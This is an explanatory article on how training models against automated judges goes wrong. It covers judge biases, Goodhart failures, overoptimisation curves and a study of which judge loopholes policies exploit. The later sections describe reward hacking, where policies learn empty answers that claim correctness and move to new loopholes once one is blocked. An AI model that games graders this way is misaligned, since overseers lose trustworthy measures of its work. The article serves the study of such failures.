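# Optimising against an unreliable automated judge

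## What an automated judge does and how it goes wrong

An automated judge is a model that scores or compares the outputs of other models in place of a person. Companies that build language models or products on top of them use judges to grade chatbot answers, summaries, code and the work of AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps). The number a judge gives, called the judge score, stands in for true quality, which means correctness where a question has a right answer and otherwise the considered preference of the people the system serves. Judges make mistakes, as human graders do. Systematic mistakes matter most, because a model trained to score well learns to produce more of whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

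### Kinds of judge and uses of a score

Most automated judges are either prompted language models or trained reward models. A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that receives written instructions and the text to grade, then writes a verdict. The practitioner's guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* describes one for the software company Honeycomb, whose product turns plain English into database queries. The prompt contained a description of the query language, guidelines, and example queries with critiques by the company's expert. The judge returned a critique and a verdict. A trained reward model scores text without needing instructions. To make one, developers usually take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs of answers in which people marked the better one, until the preferred answer tends to get the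 higher number.

Some judges receive a correct answer to compare with the one they are grading. A reference-free judge receives only the question and the answer to be graded, which makes its task harder because it must in effect work out what a correct answer would look like.

A judge can score one output at a time, for example from 1 to 7 or as pass or fail, or it can compare two and pick the better one. The choice affects how easily irrelevant features sway the verdict. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn chat questions, and rewrote the judge's less preferred answer to make it more assertive, wordy or flattering. Across four open-weight judges from 2024, the preference flipped in about 35% of direct comparisons but in only 9% of cases when the judge scored each answer alone. Tripathi and colleagues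 acknowledge that absolute scores can miss small differences that a side-by-side comparison brings out, and that one rater may give a 5 where another gives a 6.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares grading by code, by people and by models. Code that matches strings or runs tests is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it fails valid answers that come in an unexpected form. Human grading is the standard for quality, but it is slow and expensive. Model graders can handle open-ended tasks at scale, but their grades vary somewhat between runs and need calibration against human grades. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) puts the cost of a comparison at about $0.001 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4, including two calls to the model. A request such as "write a market report" has no answer key, so for many products the practical choice is between an automated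 judge and a small sample of human opinion.

Teams put the scores to four uses:

- as a training reward, which changes the weights of a model;
- to choose among candidates, which may be answers, prompts or whole models;
- as a release gate, where a new version ships only if its score on a fixed set of tasks stays high enough;
- for monitoring, where the judge reads live traffic and a falling score raises an alarm.

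The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, recommends running evaluations in the release pipeline and continuing to check production data. Training and choosing among candidate outputs both optimise against a judge directly, because an algorithm searches for outputs that score well. A release gate does this more slowly, as a team keeps the changes that pass and drops the others over many releases.

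### How scores change what a model produces

The policy is the model that developers train or select using the judge's scores. The simplest method, best-of-n selection, does not change the policy's weights. The policy writes n answers to the same question, the judge scores them all, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes a group of answers to one question and the judge scores each. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from every score and usually divides by the spread of the scores. It then makes answers that scored above the average more probable and those below it less probable. Suppose a policy writes eight answers and the judge passes two of them, one wrongly. The average is 0.25 and both passing answers score 0.75 above it, so the algorithm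 reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right one. Because the algorithm subtracts the average, only score differences within the group affect training, and a bonus the judge added equally to all eight scores would have no effect.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model's probabilities. DPO does not use a separate reward model, but an automated judge often chooses the preferred answers, and the model then learns the judge's preferences from these labels.

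All of these methods move the policy's outputs away from what it would have written at the start, and this distance is usually measured by the KL divergence. To compute it, researchers sample outputs from the trained policy, divide each output's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy, take the logarithm, and average the results. The KL divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and log 2, or about 0.69, if every answer the trained policy writes is now twice as probable as it was at the start. Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point, and researchers use it to gauge how strongly a policy has been optimised against a judge.

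Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With automated judges, this typically takes the form of overoptimisation, where training or search continues after true quality has started to fall, even though the judge's score is still rising.

### Noise, bias and miscalibration

How much harm an error does depends on its kind. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences. Random errors, which make results vary when the same procedure is repeated, are a problem of reliability, while systematic errors are a problem of validity. Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error but not systematic error.

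*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that judges can be consistent without being valid. It covered 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgements, collected in March and April 2026. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves on repeated runs, yet their verdicts depended most on the order of the answers. This is possible because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. A team that tests its judge only by running it twice will therefore miss the errors that training is most likely to exploit.

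Miscalibration is a mismatch between a judge's score and the rate at which people or an answer key would approve. For example, a judge is miscalibrated if it gives 0.9 to answers that people approve 70% of the time. It may still rank answers correctly. Best-of-n selection then works well, but a release gate set at 0.9 lets through versions that are much worse than the team believes. When the mismatch varies between types of answer, the ranking becomes less accurate too, and a policy can exploit this bias.

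### Counting the errors

A judge that gives pass-or-fail verdicts can err by passing a bad output (a false acceptance) or failing a good one (a false rejection). An audit in *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found both. The benchmark tests AI agents on long data-analysis sessions. Its judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, decides whether each answer matches a reference answer, and is also one of the five models under test. Three annotators each reviewed 150 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.

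| | People: wrong | People: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: wrong | 212 | 9 | 221 |
| Judge: right | 22 | 207 | 229 |
| Total | 234 | 216 | 450 |

The judge and the human graders disagreed on 31 of 450 answers. The judge passed 22 of the 234 wrong answers, a false-acceptance rate of 9.4%, and failed 9 of the 216 right answers, a false-rejection rate of 4.2%.

Neither rate applies to the benchmark as a whole, because Xu and colleagues balanced the sample by the judge's own verdicts, aiming at 225 passes and 225 failures (the rows of their table add up to 229 and 221). In the benchmark itself, the judge passed between 32% and 48% of answers, depending on the model that wrote them. The error rate within each verdict may carry over from the sample, where 9.6% of the passes were wrong answers and 4.1% of the failures were right answers. If it does, 1,000 answers from the weakest model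 would include 320 passes, about 31 of them wrong, and 680 failures, about 28 of them right. The false-acceptance rate would then be 4.5% and the false-rejection rate almost 9%, whereas in the sample the false-acceptance rate was the higher of the two. For the strongest model, with 48% passes, the rates would be 8.6% and 4.6%. These figures are rough, because they assume that the judge errs equally often on every model and in every subject, and because the audit drew a sixth of its cases from sports, which supplies only 3 of the benchmark's 68 tasks.

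Agreement in the audit was 93%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the best judge on MT-Bench was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matched people on 85% of the comparisons in which they had named a winner but had a kappa of 0.51. Ties probably account for part of that gap, since the 85% excludes them.

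Checking an answer against a reference is one of the easiest jobs a judge can have. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini a vaguer task in *Beyond Belief*. It read machine-written news items and accepted those it estimated an average reader would find credible and want to share. Two people who didn't know the verdicts then rated 180 of the items for trustworthiness on a five-point scale. Accepted items averaged 3.24 and rejected items averaged 2.95.

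The usual summary of such a result is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that people rated a randomly chosen accepted item higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. Random judgements give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.594, while the same calculation on the table of Xu and colleagues gives 0.93. GPT-4o-mini's weak result is partly due to the study design, since most rejections depended on whether readers would share an item, and the human raters weren't asked about that. But the judge's numerical credibility score also correlated only weakly with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.22.

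### Known biases

Researchers have identified many features that sway judges but are unrelated to quality. The best known are length, position and self-preference, and recent measurements disagree about the size of each effect.

Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. Soumik padded answers to nearly three times their length and subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter version from the share for the longer one. Three judges favoured the longer version, by 0.24 to 0.44, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter version, by 0.12. The single-author paper also claims that all the judges preferred concise answers, which contradicts its own figures. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges (a correlation below 0.011 between difference in length and verdict), but they tested ordinary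 answers without deliberate padding. The two results are compatible if padding is rare in ordinary answers, but a policy in training could make it common.

Position bias is a preference for the answer in a particular slot. Norman and colleagues measured biases from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A bias of 0.192 means that one slot won about 69% of the time instead of half. Older open-weight models do worse. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) showed every pair of answers in both orders to judges from four such families, and 55% of the verdicts reversed.

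Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of related models. Awuni and colleagues found that a model family's answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges. The evidence that judges favour answers because they are their own is weaker than commonly thought. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated earlier experiments with a control. On questions where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, they replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model and asked again. The judge often preferred that answer too, apparently because the judge could not solve the problem, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports no significant self-preference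 across ten judges after controlling for quality.

Formatting may matter more than any of these, though it has had less attention. Soumik showed five judges the same content as plain prose and with headings and bullet points, and four strongly preferred the formatted version.

### Whether people are a fit standard

All these measurements use some human verdict or answer key as the truth. Whatever an experiment uses as the truth is called the gold standard, and it is often a stronger model instead of people. One objection to relying on human verdicts is that people also disagree with one another. The two raters in the study by Kanaan and colleagues gave the same rating to only 46% of items, and one was more generous by almost a full point on average. Awuni and colleagues had three graduate-level researchers compare 400 pairs of answers, and excluded one of them under quality criteria set in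 advance. The other two agreed on 266 of the pairs, a kappa of 0.48.

Studies commonly validate a judge by its correlation with human ratings, but Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers collect those ratings in such varied ways that it is unclear what the correlation means. For example, annotators for SummEval, a standard collection of rated summaries, rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later studies asked judges for "fluency" on scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, one summary at a time or in pairs, sometimes with a different definition and in one case with none. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite work showing that a judge's correlation with human labels can look better than it should when those labels are very uncertain.

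The objection has little force on tasks with a checkable answer, but on matters of taste it changes what a true score can be. If a third of competent readers would reject an answer, there is no fact about whether it passes, so true quality has to mean something like the share of the relevant people who would approve. The alternative is to name one person whose verdict counts. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* recommends that product teams find the principal domain expert and hold the judge to that person's pass or fail verdicts. This gives a clear target, but the target is one person's taste. When that person is a company leader, the guide recommends checking their taste against user feedback.

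A judge's biases can still do harm even though people are inconsistent too. When Soumik asked two people to choose between plain and formatted versions of the same 30 answers, they chose the formatted one 57% of the time on average, close to an even split. Four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97% of cases. The sample is small, but it shows why disagreement among people and bias in a judge are different problems. A policy gains little from adding formatting when people are split on it, but a lot when a judge nearly always prefers it.

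## Why choosing by score favours the judge's errors

An output can reach the top of a ranking because it is good or because the judge made an error in its favour, and usually both play a part. Choosing by score therefore selects for such errors as well as quality, even if the judge has no bias. Random errors mostly waste effort. Errors that grow as a policy moves away from ordinary outputs do more harm, because further optimisation can then reduce true quality.

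### Selection under pure noise

Suppose a policy writes 100 answers to a question, and their true quality Q follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The judge's score is S = Q + E, where the error E is also standard normal and independent of Q.

The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so this is the expected quality with a perfect judge. The scores have variance 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2, and the highest score averages √2 × 2.51, or about 3.55. Because quality Q and error E have the same distribution and add up to the score, each accounts on average for half of any score. The winner's expected quality is therefore about 1.77, and the other 1.77 is error. The team gets 71% of the improvement it would get with a perfect judge, and the score overstates the actual improvement by a factor of two.

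The same calculation for other numbers of answers gives:

| Answers | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Quality with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The gap between score and quality widens as the search gets larger. Quality still rises, but more slowly than it would without this kind of noise.

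*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect and showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment even when every estimate is unbiased, because selection favours overestimated options. If three options are equally good and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the apparent best looks 0.85 better than it is, on average. The gap shrinks to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.07 when they are three apart, according to the *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). (The original paper gives 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.) The curse is worst among candidates of similar quality, such as many answers from one policy to one question.

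Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards the average, and noisier estimates further. If quality has variance σ² and error has variance τ², the adjustment multiplies a score's distance from the average by σ²/(σ² + τ²). In the example this factor is one half, so the forecast for the winner falls from 3.55 to 1.77, which is right on average. The same answer still wins, because halving every score leaves their order unchanged. The adjustment improves the choice only if some scores are noisier than others.

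Averaging the judge's scores over four runs would reduce noise and raise the winner's quality from 1.77 to 2.24 if the errors were independent between runs, but it would not reduce systematic errors.

### How a consistent bias reverses progress

Now suppose the judge has no noise but rewards the wrong quantity. Let x be the amount of explanatory detail in an answer, in arbitrary units, and let true quality be x − x²/4, so that some detail helps the reader but too much gets in the way. The judge's score is x.

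The slope of the quality curve is 1 − x/2, so quality rises to a peak of 1 at x = 2 and then falls, returning to zero at x = 4 and reaching −3 at x = 6. The judge's score rises steadily throughout, so it does not show where the answers start to get worse.

Ordinary validation would probably miss the problem, because the judge is wrong about the answers that training will produce, and validation uses answers from the starting policy. If those answers are spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, the correlation between score and quality is above 0.99.

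### Kinds of Goodhart failure

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that optimising a measure can break its link to a goal. The example with 100 answers is the regressional kind, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. They consider this kind unavoidable because any inexact measure produces it.

The example with x − x²/4 is extremal, because optimisation moves outputs into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The model may be too simple, such as a straight line fitted where the curve still looks straight, or the world or the instrument may start to behave differently, as when a gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional kind to interpolation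 and the extremal kind to extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate.

Causal failures occur when a feature is correlated with quality but does not produce it. Informative answers may tend to be long, but lengthening an answer does not make it more informative. Adversarial failures occur when another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. The standard example, which may not be historical, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

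A single judge can fail in several of these ways at once. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Statistical adjustment deals with regressional error, but the team needs quality measurements from the region the policy is moving into to deal with extremal error.

### Rare but very large errors

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. They are less rare under a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form applies.

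*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the effect of selecting answers by a reward model's score depends on how heavy the tail of the model's error is. When the error is normal, a very high score usually reflects both good quality and a favourable error. When the error has a much heavier tail than quality, a very high score nearly always comes from one huge error, so the expected quality of the selected answers falls back to the average of all answers as the selection threshold rises. When the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, expected quality keeps rising with the threshold.

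Heavy tails also weaken the usual safeguard, a limit on the KL divergence from the starting policy. Suppose the judge's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy could write answers with errors above 1,000 in 0.5% of cases and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by more than 5, but its KL divergence would be only about 0.07. If the error were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same rise would require a divergence of at least 12.5. A policy can therefore stay very close to its starting point on average and still get most of its reward from rare, greatly overrated answers.

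Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal. They also used an algorithm to search for high-scoring token sequences, but a policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it does not rule out rare large errors. Judges that score from 1 to 7, or only pass or fail, cannot produce the failure caused by heavy tails, because their errors are bounded.

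Light tails are not enough if the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and the judge is exactly right about very good and very bad answers. For answers within one standard deviation of the average, it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The judge is unbiased at every level of quality, yet well over 99% of the answers that score above 4 are middling ones. (Kwa and colleagues state that expected quality tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The correct limit is 1, but the lesson is the same, since much better answers exist and selection by score misses them.)

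### The first measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure carefully how true quality changes as optimisation continues. They needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of the pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3-type policy against each proxy, by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

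The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. The square root is a natural choice because the score of the answer selected by best-of-n grows roughly in proportion to d. The highest of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 log n), and the divergence of best-of-n selection is log n − (n − 1)/n.

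For best-of-n selection, the gold score relative to the starting policy is

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β governs the decline. The slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), and the gold score there is α²/(4β). It returns to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. The curve x − x²/4 is the case with α = 1 and β = 1/4.

For reinforcement learning, with different values of α and β, the form is

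R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here the gold score has slope α − β − β log d, so it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. It falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out as the peak. Gao and colleagues note that this form probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

These are fitted curves and do not follow from a theory. However, Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This is a modest extrapolation, since d grows only from about 2.4 to 3.2 over that range. Best-of-n selection moves away from the starting policy so slowly that a full reversal is hard to reach. If the peak were at n = 1,000, the formula would put the return to zero at about 50 billion samples.

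Larger proxies gave higher peaks in gold score and weaker declines. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but going through the same 2,000 four times did not. A larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but it did not over-optimise more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

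Noise alone cannot explain the decline. Gao and colleagues prove that if quality is normally distributed and the error is independent of quality and either normally distributed or confined to a narrow range, expected quality rises whenever the score does. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure, in which the policy leaves the range of answers where the proxy was reliable. Kwa and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from their light-tailed reward models, in which quality declines only if the errors depend on it. Neither group identified the features responsible. Quality does not always rise at first, and in some runs against a judge that accepts plausible wrong answers, true accuracy never improves.

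### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty can keep a policy from moving so far that quality falls. In reinforcement learning experiments by Gao and colleagues, penalties of various strengths raised the proxy score reached at any given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty acted like early stopping, because the policy settled at a smaller distance along the same curve of gold score against divergence. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings, so it does not show that KL penalties never help.

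A penalty or an early stop can still prevent the decline if it takes effect near the peak. The peak is hard to locate because the judge's score continues to rise past it. A team therefore has to measure true quality at intervals during training, with human labels or an answer key, and keep the version that did best. Even a small set of labels can reveal a large fall, but using a few labels to choose the best of many versions reintroduces the optimiser's curse.

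A limit on KL divergence also does not carry over from one method to another. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, and it reached a somewhat higher peak. Some of the divergence may come from changes that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of divergence, the two methods looked much more alike.

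Another option is to replace the judge along the way. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers retrained the proxy on fresh labels in k equal rounds. Each round covers a distance d/k, so the total is

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The gain from retraining is βd log k, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test this calculation. It implies that retraining makes up only for the losses that β describes, not those from ordinary noise, which lower α.

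### Direct preference optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with other loss functions, IPO and SLiC. For each they tried seven strengths of the constraint that holds the policy near its starting point. The gold standard was the share of the models' summaries that GPT-4 preferred to those in the dataset.

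Win rates first rose and then fell as the constraint loosened. Under loose constraints, models often did best only a quarter of the way through their first pass over the training data. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Penalising length did not remove the problem.

The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The data support a curve with a peak but do not determine its exact shape, and extrapolations far beyond the measured range would depend on the formula chosen.

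Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to training data that don't fully determine the policy. Suppose three possible answers, A, B and C, are equally probable under the starting model, and one label ranks A above B while another ranks B above A. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, and is lowest when the two are equal. A policy that writes A and B half the time each meets this condition, but so does one that almost always writes C, which is in neither comparison, and writes A and B equally rarely. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can shift probability towards answers that nobody has compared. Rafailov and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial task, where all three methods put substantial probability on sequences absent from the training data.

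Neither of the usual training statistics, the loss and the model's accuracy at ranking preference pairs, was strongly related to the win rate. So, as with reinforcement learning, finding the peak required a separate measurement of quality.

### How far the data allow optimisation to go

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but could not give a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one in a paper from September 2026. The achievable gain in quality grows in proportion to

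√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the limit on KL divergence.

They derive this from a simplified model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ, and a random fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given question. Two separate ceilings then apply. The first comes from K. A general inequality states that the average of any function f under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. If f is t times the difference between an answer's quality and the average, this gives

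gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Best-of-100 selection has a divergence of 3.62, for which the ceiling is 2.69 standard deviations. A perfect judge in the noise example achieved 2.51, slightly below it.

The second ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the question. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can at best pick the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The gain cannot exceed either ceiling, so the formula contains a minimum. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a policy that come within a constant factor of the bound, and they extend the result to noisy labels.

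The formula implies steeply diminishing returns from collecting more comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises √log M by only about 40%. It also suggests how hard to optimise. Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence K of about log(pM), since a smaller K leaves possible gains unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Ten times as much data would justify raising K by about 2.3. If one answer in a thousand were relevant, 300,000 comparisons would support a K of about 5.7, roughly that of best-of-800 selection. These figures are too uncertain to use as settings, because nobody knows p for a real dataset and the formula leaves constant factors unspecified.

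The theorem limits what the best possible use of the data can achieve, so it describes a plateau and does not predict a decline. Only experiments can measure the harm from optimising a flawed proxy for too long.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n selection reached with each proxy. They did not train a policy, but they also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the same answers to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

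With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation between ten training-set sizes, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from √log M. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, the tests favoured √log M. Noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, lowered the fits to around 95%. In this setting, the results are strong evidence that growth with more data is very slow, but weaker evidence for the square root.

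The experiment also cannot show how much of the improvement came from more varied data, because Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding questions, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset covered two questions and the largest a thousand. Extra comparisons on the same questions might help less.

### A model as the gold standard

All three of these sets of experiments used another model, rather than people, as the gold standard for quality. They therefore show what happens when a policy exploits the differences between two automated judges, but they cannot detect errors that both judges share.

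An example from Gao and colleagues shows the problem. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, best-of-n selection picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored much higher on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. With 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole as a "structural vulnerability" that lets water in. That answer had a gold score of 0.55, so the gold curve shows a recovery, though most people would call it a worse answer to the riddle than the sponge.

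Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated, and that their setting leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want. If the proxy and the gold model both score some feature too highly, adding it raises both scores and looks like real progress. Human ratings might then peak earlier or lower than the published curves suggest. The general shape is plausible for human judgements too, since the x − x²/4 example needs only a bias that grows with optimisation. But a team cannot take a safe stopping point from these experiments and apply it to its own users. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

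## Which errors a model exploits first, and how fast

Overoptimisation curves show when quality starts to fall, but not which of the judge's errors the policy has learned to exploit. An audit may find a dozen flaws in a judge, yet a policy in training typically exploits only one or two. Which ones it exploits depends on the answers it writes as well as on the judge's error rates, because a flaw does no harm if the policy never writes the answers that trigger it.

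### Exposure

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a flawed pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it, because training acts on answers the policy has sampled and makes unrewarded ones less probable. If a share p of the policy's answers contain the pattern and the judge accepts a share a of those, the pattern earns a reward in a share p × a of all answers. This product is the pattern's exposure. Multiplying it by the number of answers per training step gives the expected number of rewards per step.

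*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used exposure to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. In one run, the policy generated 256 answers to maths problems per step, and the judge was known to accept two kinds of empty answer, each containing a claim to be correct but no solution.

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the policy's answers | 2.13% | 0.59% |
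| Judge's false-acceptance rate | 61% | 90% |
| Expected rewards per step | 3.3 | 1.4 |

Pattern B fooled the judge more reliably than pattern A, but the policy wrote A 3.6 times as often as B, so A earned more than twice as many rewards. The policy was exploiting A by step 60 and never started exploiting B.

Exposure can also be used to predict roughly when exploitation will begin. If a pattern needs a fairly fixed number of rewards to take hold, doubling its exposure should halve the time it takes. In the runs of Lyu and colleagues, the step at which exploitation began was roughly 280 divided by the expected number of rewards per step. For pattern A, the forecast was step 82, with a 90% window from 44 to 153.

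### Testing the prediction

Lyu and colleagues used a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters as the policy and trained it with GRPO for 300 steps per run. Their judges saw the correct answer and had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it. The study covered 14 patterns of answer that contained no real mathematical work but that at least some judges were known to accept. To measure false acceptance, Lyu and colleagues submitted a fixed example of each pattern as the answer to 471 problems.

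The policy almost never wrote such answers by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers fitted any of the 14 patterns. Even a judge that accepted all of them would have given fewer than 0.03 rewards per step, about one-seventieth of the lowest exposure at which exploitation began in the main runs. Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of them replaced with answers that fitted the patterns. Each pattern appeared at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. They rotated the rates across three versions of the policy, so that a pattern's frequency varied while the judge's response to it stayed the same.

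Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs with seven judges, including three control runs without seeding. They counted a flaw as exploited once wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted had risen by five percentage points at two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-acceptance rate in only six of these runs and was the most frequent in two, and in five it was neither.

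The 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, and seeding had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than one would expect in practice. Lyu and colleagues addressed both limitations with six further runs, each from its own starting policy, in which two patterns together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions, and recorded the predictions before training. The predictions based on exposure were correct about which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs. In two of them, this was the less frequent pattern, which the judge accepted three times as often as the other.

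The false-acceptance rate is still useful. Across all combinations of run and pattern in the 24 runs with the four core judges, it separated exploited from unexploited patterns with an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure. A team that can audit only its judge will have a good list of the flaws likely to be exploited, but may be wrong about which will be exploited first. The judge's accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers was no help, with an AUC of 0.379.

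Blocking one flaw did little to delay exploitation. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one of the patterns. In the two runs where the rule blocked the original winner, the policy exploited another pattern only 10 and 20 steps later. Exposure predicted the new winner in three of the four runs, while the false-acceptance rate predicted it in none.

### Why only hard questions led to exploitation

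Lyu and colleagues classed a problem as hard if the original policy got one or two of eight attempts right, and easy if it got five to seven right. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, seven showed exploitation only on the hard set and none only on the easy set. Some patterns on easy problems were rewarded up to 9.4 times per step and still did not spread.

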